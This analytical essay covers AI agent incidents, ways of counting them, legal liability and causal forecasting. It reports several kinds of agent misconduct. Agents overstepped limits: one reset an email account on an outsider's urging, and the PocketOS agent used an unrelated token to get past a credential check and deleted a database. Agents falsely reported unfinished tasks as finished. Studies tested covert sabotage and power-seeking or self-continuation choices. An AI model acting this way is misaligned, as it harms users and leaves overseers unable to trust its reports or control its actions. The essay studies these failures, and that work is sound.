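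The paper presents eleven case studies. In one, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting email. As she kept pressing, Ash looked for alternatives and offered what it called a "nuclear" option, resetting the whole email account on its machine. She approved this twice. Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Natalie, an outsider, had talked Chris's agent into wrecking his email setup without having to break into anything.

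In other case studies, agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed impersonators, or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In one case with no attacker, the team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction gave it no reason to stop. The team first asked the agent to devise its own way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

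The main advantage of the study over an anecdote is that the investigators know what was supposed to happen. They chose the models, wrote the instructions, decided who owned each agent and kept the logs. They could also check an agent's report against the state of the machine, and in several cases they found that an agent had not finished a task it said it had finished. Anyone who reads Baude's screenshot has to rely on Baude for that comparison. The paper also reports some attacks that failed, whereas people seldom post online about an agent that did no damage.

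Shapira and colleagues tested the agents under unusual conditions. They removed restrictions on the agents' tools, gave some agents administrator rights, and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent. They say that a single counterexample is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, and that they were not trying to estimate failure rates. They also say that when they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only its observable behaviour and what it reported. Their findings would therefore hold even if the agents only predicted text.

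### Counting the reports

None of this shows how often agents do damage. The largest attempt at a count is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and community forums. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records and then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. They report that in 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

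Their breakdown gives a smaller number for confirmed damage:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| – deleted files, code or databases | 65 |
| – disrupted services or vehicles | 30 |
| – false or corrupted records | 23 |
| – lost or wasted money | 19 |

In 137 cases, a system suffered damage, somebody lost money, or an agent took unauthorised actions in a user's name. That leaves 51 of the 188 cases for the other two categories, but the table gives those categories 81, so the three add up to 218, which is 30 too many. Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They may have put some cases in two categories, or included some that did involve an attacker. For actual damage, 137 is a better figure than 188, because the other 51 or so cases seem to consist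 of leaks, excess access and safeguards that failed without clear further harm.

Even the 137 are a mixed group, including robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. The write-up also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane and Railway had both confirmed the recovery a month earlier. One outdated summary does not discredit the count, but it shows how an early version of a story can end up in a database and stay there.

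Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) opens with OpenAI models that broke out of an internal test and hacked the company Hugging Face. It is part of a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, Cyera's product for protecting against agents. Cyera therefore also benefits if the problem looks large, which is a reason to check how it counted the incidents but does not make them false.

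The number of cases depends heavily on the criteria used. Adversa AI, another security company, counts nine publicly documented cases in fourteen months in which a coding agent destroyed data. Cyera counts 65 deletions over a longer period, and Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports. Adversa AI estimates that users had switched off the safeguards in only about half of its nine cases.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents in business. They also think the public cases are a fraction of the total, because organisations keep many incidents quiet or never notice them.

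### Counting the actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers, whether or not anything went wrong. Claude classified each call using the surrounding context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

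An irreversible action need not be harmful. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is often what the user wanted. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on facts that the call may not show. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume looked irreversible, even to Crane, until Railway recovered the data. Clearing out an old test folder can look harmless even when the folder contains 614 links to live files.

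Anthropic reports other limits. Its researchers could not tell real use from tests, and they believe that many of the riskiest calls were evaluations. They could not group calls into sessions or, for privacy reasons, read the underlying data. When they checked the method by hand, they found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, so the figure for human involvement is an upper bound. They may also have missed later human review or other safeguards outside the visible context. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and all of the calls came from one company's models.

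It is tempting to divide Cyera's 137 cases by Anthropic's million calls. The relation between public reports and harm is roughly this:

reports = N × h × r

Here N is the number of actions that agents take, h is the harm rate, or the share of those actions that do damage, and r is the share of damaging actions that somebody makes public and a researcher then finds. Cyera's total gives the left-hand side. Anthropic's sample describes the kinds of action that make up N for its own models over a few months, but it does not give their total number or show which did damage. Neither source gives r. If people publicise one deletion in ten, Cyera's 65 deletions imply a total of 650, and if they publicise one in a thousand, the total is 65,000. Reports may have risen since December 2025 because there are more agents, because agents have become more dangerous, or because journalists have become more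 interested in them.

No one could determine h by studying the sample more closely, either. If an agent did serious damage once in a million calls, the sample would contain about one case, and the researchers would have to recognise it without knowing what happened next.

The answer would also depend on the unit. Suppose that each call has a chance p of doing serious damage, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such call in a session of n calls is:

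1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000, a session of 10 calls carries a risk of about 0.01%, and a session of 1,000 calls about 1%. Calls in a real session are not independent, since an agent that has gone wrong once may well go wrong again, but longer sessions are clearly riskier. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch remained at about 45 seconds.

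People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, perhaps because they watch the work as it happens instead of approving each step. A harm rate measured among beginners might not hold for the same people a year later.

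To measure how often agents do damage, someone would have to choose a set of ordinary sessions in advance and follow each one to its end. They would then check what happened to the files, the accounts and the people who received messages, even in sessions where nobody complained.

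## What real damage proves and who answers for it

Nobody knows how often agents do damage, but the reply to the "mere prediction" objection needs only one confirmed case. Applied to a deletion, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent issued a command to delete some files.
2. The command reached a live system, which deleted them.
3. Somebody lost something of value as a result.
4. What a command does, once the harness has it, does not depend on why the model wrote it.
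5. Therefore the loss is as large as if the agent had meant to cause it, and "it was only predicting text" is no reason to discount it.

The first three premises need checking case by case. TV4 denies that the first holds for its lost season. The second is false in the tests by Ruan and colleagues, because a language model simulated the file system. The third is true of the 30 hours of disruption at PocketOS, but not of the data, which Railway recovered.

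The fourth premise is the independence claim, under the same conditions as before, and it covers only single calls. An agent that meant to destroy Ana's photographs might have gone on to look for her backup. So the conclusion applies to the commands the agent issued, not to everything a malicious agent would have done. With that limit the argument is valid, and for the PocketOS outage, which both companies confirm, it also seems to me undeniably sound.

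People usually want more from the argument than its conclusion. They want it to show that precautions are warranted, and that takes a further premise, namely that something similar could happen again. One confirmed deletion shows that it is possible, which should be enough for anyone who thought a text predictor could not delete things. Whether a given precaution is worth its price is then a matter of whether

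p × L > C

where p is the chance of the loss over some period, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the precaution, assuming that it would prevent the whole loss. If a backup costs Ana €50 a year and she would pay €5,000 to get her originals back, the backup is worth buying as long as the chance of losing them within the year is above 1%. She need not decide whether her agent has goals. She does need a rough idea of p, and the reply does not supply one. When a precaution is cheap and the possible loss is large, even a small p will do, so the argument supports backups much better than it supports giving up agents.

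A victim has a complaint only if somebody owed her more care than they took. If lightning destroys Ana's laptop, she has a loss but nobody to complain to. People assume that the victim here has a complaint as well as a loss, but nobody in the five steps owed her that care, so the law has to establish who did.

### A script with one bad line

Now suppose that Ana never used an agent. She wrote a shell script, a text file of commands that the computer runs in order, and it contains this line:

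```
rm -rf "$THUMBS"/*
```

The line is meant to delete everything in the folder whose location an earlier line stored under the name THUMBS. But Ana misspelled the name in the earlier line, so THUMBS is empty and the command applies to the whole disk. The computer deletes every file her account has permission to delete, including the photographs, without a confirmation prompt.

The five steps are all still true if "agent" and "model" are replaced with "script". The script has no goals, so the steps cannot establish that anything has goals.

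Real effects cannot establish misalignment either. An agent's harmful action is misaligned if the model registered that its user or developer would not want it and took it anyway. If the model registered nothing of the kind, the action was a mistake. The effects don't show which it was, since the script registers nothing and can delete the same photographs.

The damage also doesn't show that the same thing will happen again. The script will wipe the disk every time it runs with THUMBS empty, but we know this from reading the line. If Ana had typed the same command by hand in a moment of inattention, the disk would look the same, but she would probably never do it again.

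The comparison with a buggy script is about what damage can prove. It doesn't imply that an agent is just a buggy script, though some people take it that way. When a request is refused, a script stops or moves on to its next line. The PocketOS agent had a credential that did not match, so it found a different token in an unrelated file and used that. A cleanup script would do this only if somebody had written it to. It is fair to ask whether this difference reveals anything about goals, but the evidence for an answer is in the steps the agent took. We would have the same evidence if Railway had refused the request and nobody had lost anything.

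### Two bad inferences

Real harm does not by itself show that a threat is real, though people easily infer one from the other. "Threat" can mean a hazard, such as a cracked dam, or an adversary, such as a blackmailer. The inference to a hazard needs a premise about whether the harm will recur, and the inference to an adversary needs one about what the system is after; a deletion alone establishes neither. Headline writers who called the PocketOS agent "rogue" implied that it was an adversary, but their evidence would also have fitted an ordinary script.

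The script also shows that a system without goals can be unsafe. Some people who worry about AI once seriously hoped that language models would be safe because they lacked goals. They thought danger would come from systems like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing to win, while a language model would only continue text. So perhaps one could write a document that lists engineering problems with their solutions, leave the last solution blank, and have the model fill it in without using any system that had goals.

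Language models are not inherently safe, whether or not anyone calls them agents and whether or not they are "just" predicting. One writer who used to think they were later explained why that view fails. Systems that predict text and systems that play games for reward are less different than they look, because one can set up next-token prediction as a game with a reward for each correct guess, and can set up many games as next-token prediction. Both kinds also learn a good deal about the world in training. Whether a model is dangerous depends on the computation it performs, and one can learn very little about that computation from how well the model predicts text.

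This is a good general form of the reply. But the writer adds, in parentheses, that some choices of architecture and training are more dangerous than others because they change the probability of ending up with a dangerous computation. This concedes most of the rejoinder, since anyone who wants to lower that probability has to care how the model came to be as it is. The writer also allows that the range of actions open to a model might affect how capable it has to be before it can do harm, but doubts that this matters much for the worst catastrophes. It matters a great deal for deletions. In a chat window without tools, the model behind the PocketOS agent could have written the same request, and the database would not have been deleted.

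### "Moot", and for whom

The difference between playing an agent and being one, which Shanahan and colleagues call "a little moot", is entirely moot for someone deciding what an agent may access. Ana can store a backup out of the agent's reach without first deciding which of the two she is guarding against.

The difference matters to someone choosing a repair, as in the hypothetical case of the model that deleted its monitoring code. People who say it doesn't matter for safety are usually generalising from the first kind of decision.

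### Whether it is an agent at all

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems built on language models do not meet any of the usual sets of criteria for agency. They write that an agent must at least be distinct from its environment, act, and pursue goals in a way that responds to what happens. We have to be able to pick out a system before asking whether it meets this minimum, so they set four conditions: an observer can tell the agent from its surroundings, it remains the same agent during a session, it is recognisably the same in other sessions, and its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another.

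They attribute the problem to the underlying language model, which has no memory between requests and chooses its output partly at random. Small changes in wording can greatly change what it does, and it receives all its information about the world as text, which may be incomplete or misleading. Developers add memory and tools to compensate, but on this account the memory is only more text in the prompt, and the model can still write contradictory tool calls.

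Perrier and Bennett accept that tools let a model's text trigger real actions, so their argument is not the "mere prediction" objection. They conclude that people who treat these systems as normal agents will rely on them too much, which should worry the objector. They answer the retort that only functionality matters by saying that identity problems may matter little in some uses but could be serious in complex, high-stakes planning. Unlike a human being, who remains the same person however anyone describes them, an agent may act differently when the description that sets it up changes.

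Their case rests on how language models work more than on measurements of agents. They say the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question, and they call their claim that more stability must mean less versatility a conjecture. Agents that work without interruption for 45 minutes presumably have some continuity within a session. I find the point about separate sessions harder to answer. If somebody asks which agent deleted the PocketOS volume, one could name Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6, or that one session. If an agent apologises and promises never to do it again, the next session will have no record of the promise unless someone saves it and puts it into the prompt.

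The reply still holds despite all this, because it uses "agent" only as a label for a model with its harness, and "system" would work as well. But the case for holding the agent responsible is weaker. Blaming or deterring something is of little use if it may not exist tomorrow in the sense that blame requires.

### The people who gave it access

After the PocketOS deletion, many readers wanted to discuss Crane rather than the model, with some reason. Whoever gives an agent a powerful token, or lets it run without confirmation, could have prevented the damage without a theory of language models and, unlike the model, can pay for it. The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the same point in legal terms in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They write that human beings are "always the real parties in interest" and answer for their choices, including the choice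 to use AI at all.

But "the people who granted access" is a poor description of the people involved. Crane's choices mattered, but so did Railway's choices about tokens and confirmation. The phrase also leaves out Cursor and Anthropic, the two companies that could change how the agent behaves for everyone else.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) includes the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan on this problem. She points out that law has dealt with nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. It could do so because each had human officeholders whom a court could locate, question and replace. An AI agent can act in the world with no legal status and, in some cases, no identifiable human in that position. She argues that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this, and that the real question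 is enforcement.

### Contracts that nobody read

Courts and legislatures cannot wait for an agreed theory of what language models are, and in contract law they settled a version of the problem long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted. As Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains, the act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start or respond to an action "without review or action by an individual". The definition does not require the agent to understand or intend anything.

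Under Section 14, as printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and a person may also form one. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same rule in almost the same words.

The drafters thought of such a program as a tool. Because a tool has no will of its own, they reasoned that its acts count as the user's and that the user generally answers for the results. People who raise the "mere prediction" objection start from the same premise but conclude that the act counts for less. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

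Suppose Ana's agent orders 500 picture frames from an online shop when she wanted five. She may well have a contract for 500. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, people may get out of such a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and companies cannot remove this protection in their terms. Companies therefore add confirmation prompts and limits on the size of purchases. Ana's protection depends on whether she had a chance to catch the mistake, regardless of why the model wrote 500.

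Section 14 is only about forming contracts. It is no help with the photographs.

### A chatbot's mistake about a fare

The most widely cited case about a chatbot concerned something it said rather than a tool call. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date of the ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

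In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but in the decision it is Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that it "makes no difference" whether information comes from a chatbot or a static page.

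Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers decided the case without knowing whether the chatbot ran on a language model or a list of canned answers. He did have to find negligence, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

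A few days after the Moffatt decision, Steve Hedley wrote to other legal academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) that it was a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The criticism is understandable, because Rivers did not discuss what reasonable care for a chatbot would involve. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools. The decision is good evidence that a tribunal can resolve such a claim without examining how the chatbot works, but it is not much evidence of what a higher court would do.

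### California removes a defence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill AB 316, cites the Air Canada case as an attempt to blame the AI itself. It reports no example of a defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, which the bill was meant to rule out in advance. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

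AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, so the statute does not make anyone liable who was not liable before.

On its face, this statute is aimed at a defendant who argues that the machine acted by itself, which is the opposite of the "mere prediction" objection that it did not really act. But a company making either argument would be drawing the court's attention to the nature of the machine and away from the company. The "mere prediction" defense would have trouble in court even without a statute, because a company that says "It was only predicting text" has not denied that it released the product, that the files are gone or that the release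 led to their loss.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence of causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) records that Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final text expressly allows defendants to present all three kinds. A company that is barred from arguing that the agent acted alone may therefore still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did. To assess that argument, a court will need to hear something about why the agent did so.

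### Deleted files under European product law

The European Union has come closest to writing a rule for Ana's case. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new directive on defective products into national law, and that the directive imposes liability regardless of fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products that go on the market after that deadline. An agent already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules unless an update substantially modifies it.

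A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, a standard based on the public's expectations rather than on anything in the machine. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, which largely rules out the defence that the manufacturer never told the product to behave that way.

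The directive mentions files deleted from a hard drive. Compensation can include the cost of recovering them, though there may be no material loss to compensate if the owner can restore them free of charge from a backup. But this protection covers only private individuals, and it excludes data they use even partly for professional purposes. That would exclude nearly every deletion described so far. PocketOS is a company, and Baude's lecture notes would be professional data even if he worked where the directive applies. If Ana uses her photographs to attract clients, the directive would not compensate her for losing them, though she might still have a claim in contract or under national law on fault. Pure financial loss does not trigger liability by itself, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt.

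For someone who does qualify, the rules on proof matter more than the definition of a defect, because almost no consumer can prove what went wrong inside a neural network. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court has required it, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. An agent that deletes a directory when its user asks it to rename it looks to me like an obvious malfunction, but no court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

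This is about as far as a legal system can go in setting the mechanism aside, but the mechanism still matters. Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may limit this "development risk" defence, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that their drafts already differ on it. The defence could matter a good deal for language models. Whether anyone could have discovered a flaw depends on what sort of flaw it was and which tests would have revealed it.

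### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin deal with the harder verbs, such as "defamed" and "defrauded", that usually require a state of mind. They start from the view that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and point out that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by having a machine do what its employees used to do.

Their solution has two parts, both long familiar in law. The first is for courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the actor had in mind. Nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

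They argue that the law considers real states of mind largely to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats understood their effect, because people might otherwise censor their own lawful speech out of fear. A program has no such freedom to protect, so this reason for a more lenient standard doesn't apply. This argument is stronger than the premise that AI lacks intentions, which they mostly assert. It would still have force if some agents turned out to have intentions of a sort, and would weaken only if those agents also had liberties worth protecting.

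Suppose someone asks a language model about a man's crimes, and it lists several he never committed. Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and they think it makes no sense to ask whether it acted with malice. In their view, its designers have duties to choose training material with reasonable care, test, filter, warn, and keep updating the system as problems emerge.

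An ascribed intention is a legal device. If a court one day presumes that an agent intended to wipe a disk, the ruling will not be evidence that the agent had that intention, just as a corporation's legal personality is not evidence that it has feelings. I still expect people to cite such rulings as evidence.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would give evidence about the agent a larger role. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed new strategies, and lists factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Gervais and Nay do not want to make agents legal persons. In the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their view, the attribution of intent and responsibility "can operate without status". A judge applying factors such as persistence would need to know quite a lot about how the agent works, whereas Ayres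 and Balkin prefer rules that seldom require such knowledge.

### How the cause gets back in

Liability depends mainly on whether the company took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, the same inequality Ana used for her backup. A company cannot estimate that probability, and a court cannot decide what the estimate should have been, without some idea of what makes agents go wrong.

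Foreseeability depends on causes in the same way, and it changes over time. The first time an agent's cleanup followed a link out of a test folder and into live files, its maker might have argued that nobody could have expected it. Once newspapers have reported the explanation, the next maker will find that argument much harder to make. Explaining an incident raises the standard of care for everyone who could have read the explanation. Without an explanation, the incident raises that standard much less, because people learn only that agents sometimes delete things, not what to test.

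The cause also affects who pays for Ana's loss, and how much. If the model confused a folder with its subfolder, and the company's own tests had repeatedly shown it doing so, the company was negligent to release it without a check. If a web page had planted the instruction, the attacker is to blame, but under the European directive a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. An agent that obeys instructions from unfamiliar web pages may well be defective. If Ana had switched off confirmations against clear advice, a court in Europe or California might reduce her award for her own fault.

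Still, a court usually needs only a rough account of the cause, enough to judge what a careful company could have known and done. In February 2023, Air Canada admitted to Moffatt in writing that its chatbot had used "misleading words", and said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt won compensation even though nobody explained to the tribunal why the chatbot had got the rule wrong.

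## Why forecasting the next incident depends on the cause

A court judges a loss that has already happened, but Ana has to decide whether to let an agent work on her website again, and how to set things up if she does. She needs to know how likely another deletion is under conditions slightly different from last time.

Let A be the act she is worried about, c the new context, and E her evidence so far, including the first incident. Then:

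P(A | c, E) = Σₘ P(m | E) × P(A | m, c)

The left-hand side is the chance of the act in the new context, given the evidence. On the right, m is a possible cause of the first incident. P(m | E) is the probability that m was the cause, given the evidence, and P(A | m, c) is how often an agent in which m is at work would do the same thing in the new context. She multiplies these two numbers for each possible cause, and Σₘ means that she adds up the results.

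This works only if the causes cover every possibility without overlapping, so a careful list ends with "something else". Each cause also has to be a lasting tendency, or knowing it would not help her predict tomorrow's behaviour. Once she knows the cause and the new context, the old evidence must not change her prediction.

The cause dropped out of the earlier equation because the harness already had the call. Here Ana wants to predict the call, so the cause stays in.

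### A deletion with three possible causes

This example and all its numbers are invented. Ana now has the agent work on a test copy of her website. The copy contains links to some of her live folders, like the junctions in the Reddit developer's mirror, and during one task the agent deletes a live folder. It may have misread which folder was live. It may have known the folder was live but thought it had permission to delete it. Or it may have deleted the folder, without thinking it had permission, to get around something that was blocking the task.

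Before the deletion, Ana would have called these three tendencies equally likely. She estimates that an agent that misreads links would delete a live folder in 20% of such tasks, and an agent with either of the other tendencies in 10%. The deletion therefore counts in favour of misreading:

P(misread | deletion) = (⅓ × 0.20) / (⅓ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅓ × 0.10) = 0.50

The other two causes get 0.25 each. If she changes nothing, the chance of a deletion in the next such task is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.15.

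She considers two fixes. She could change the agent's instructions to explicitly ban deleting live folders, or she could remove the links from the test copy.

| Cause | Probability after one deletion | Deletion rate, nothing changed | Rate with the ban | Rate without the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread which folder was live | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Thought it had permission | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
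| Pushed on when blocked | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| **Chance of another deletion** | | **0.15** | **0.12** | **0.05** |

The ban doesn't prevent misreading, because an agent that thinks it is working on a copy won't think the ban applies. It stops an agent that thought it had permission, and occasionally deters one that keeps going when blocked. Removing the links helps only with misreading, but misreading is the most likely cause and has the highest rate. Many people would first respond to an incident like this by emphatically forbidding the action, which would barely reduce the risk here.

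If Ana knew the cause for certain, she would need only one row of the table. If the cause was misreading, the ban is useless and removing the links solves the problem. If the agent thought it had permission, the reverse is true. If it kept going when blocked, the ban is slightly better, but a rate of 8% is still bad, so she should look for a third fix.

She doesn't need to be certain of the cause to choose a fix, though. If the other two causes remain equally likely, removing the links is better whenever the probability of misreading is above 3/13, or about 23%. If both fixes are easy to make, she can do both, which leaves a risk of 0.02, all of it from the third cause.

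If she ran the same task many more times and counted the deletions, she might still not know what the ban would do. If the rate settled at 20%, she would know that the agent misreads links, but at 10% two causes would still be possible. More runs would not separate them, because they produce deletions equally often in that setting. Yet the ban would end the deletions in one case and hardly affect them in the other.

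The rates in the table are much more exact than anything Ana could know. But the choice between fixes depends mostly on which rates are close to zero, and she can partly judge that by common sense. Finding out which row applies is harder, and investigators have developed methods for it.

### Forecasting from counts alone

Many useful forecasts can be made without knowing causes. A car insurer can predict next year's claims fairly well from this year's without knowing why any particular driver crashed. Similarly, if agents keep doing the same kinds of task in the same kinds of setting, we can count how often they do damage and expect about the same rate to continue.

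Serious damage is rare, so the count is often zero. If an agent has the same independent probability p of doing damage in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule to medical researchers when nobody in a drug trial has had a bad reaction, and warns them not to conclude that the drug causes none. After 3,000 clean runs, an agent's rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean serious damage in about 1,000 of every million tasks.

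Tests of AI agents are often much smaller. Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each in a simulated laboratory, where the agent had objected to an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. Ten models never sabotaged it. The 3/n rule is rough for so few runs, but an exact calculation puts the upper bound on each of those models' sabotage rates at about 14%. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to establish that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

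A clean record is still quite good evidence against common failures, but very poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong the evidence is at different rates of harm. Suppose a model produces something harmful in response to either 1% or 0.5% of test prompts, and you want to know which. If 520 prompts produce nothing harmful, the odds shift about fourteenfold towards the lower rate, which is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean record shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

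A clean record can also contain more information than a zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin from the fact that a model may refuse a request nearly every time and still comply once in a thousand attempts. They call this small chance the request's elicitation probability. Instead of recording only whether anything went wrong in testing, they estimate the probability for each test query and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the set of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they expect a straight line:

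−log(−log Q(n)) = α + β log n

They fit α and β to the ten highest values in the test set. With a thousand queries, they can measure how the probability rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. They then extend the line to predict the probability for the top 0.001%, which might turn up once in 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. In the misuse tests, which covered requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also tried the method on misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of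 a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the likelier one. They concede that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

The best recent evidence that counting can forecast misbehaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real use after the release. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

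For GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, an even cruder method that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Neither method uses any theory of why models misbehave. For someone who runs a chatbot with hundreds of millions of fairly typical conversations, this is a strong argument for counting incidents before investigating their causes.

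### When the next context is different

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Williams and colleagues likewise describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

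All methods based on counting need this assumption, because a count estimates an average over the contexts in which somebody did the counting:

observed rate ≈ Σ꜀ P(c) × P(A | c)

Here P(c) is the share of runs that took place in context c. The average stays the same as long as the mix of contexts does, so we can forecast it without knowing which causes produced it. If the mix changes, the new average may be far from the old one.

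Suppose Ana's agent does misread links, but she has only run it in folders without any. It could complete 3,000 tasks without a deletion, and the 3/n rule would put its deletion rate below one in 1,000. Then she gives it a folder with links, and the rate rises to one in five. The bound was correct for the folders she had tested. Someone who knew that the agent misreads links would have expected deletions once links appeared, despite its perfect record.

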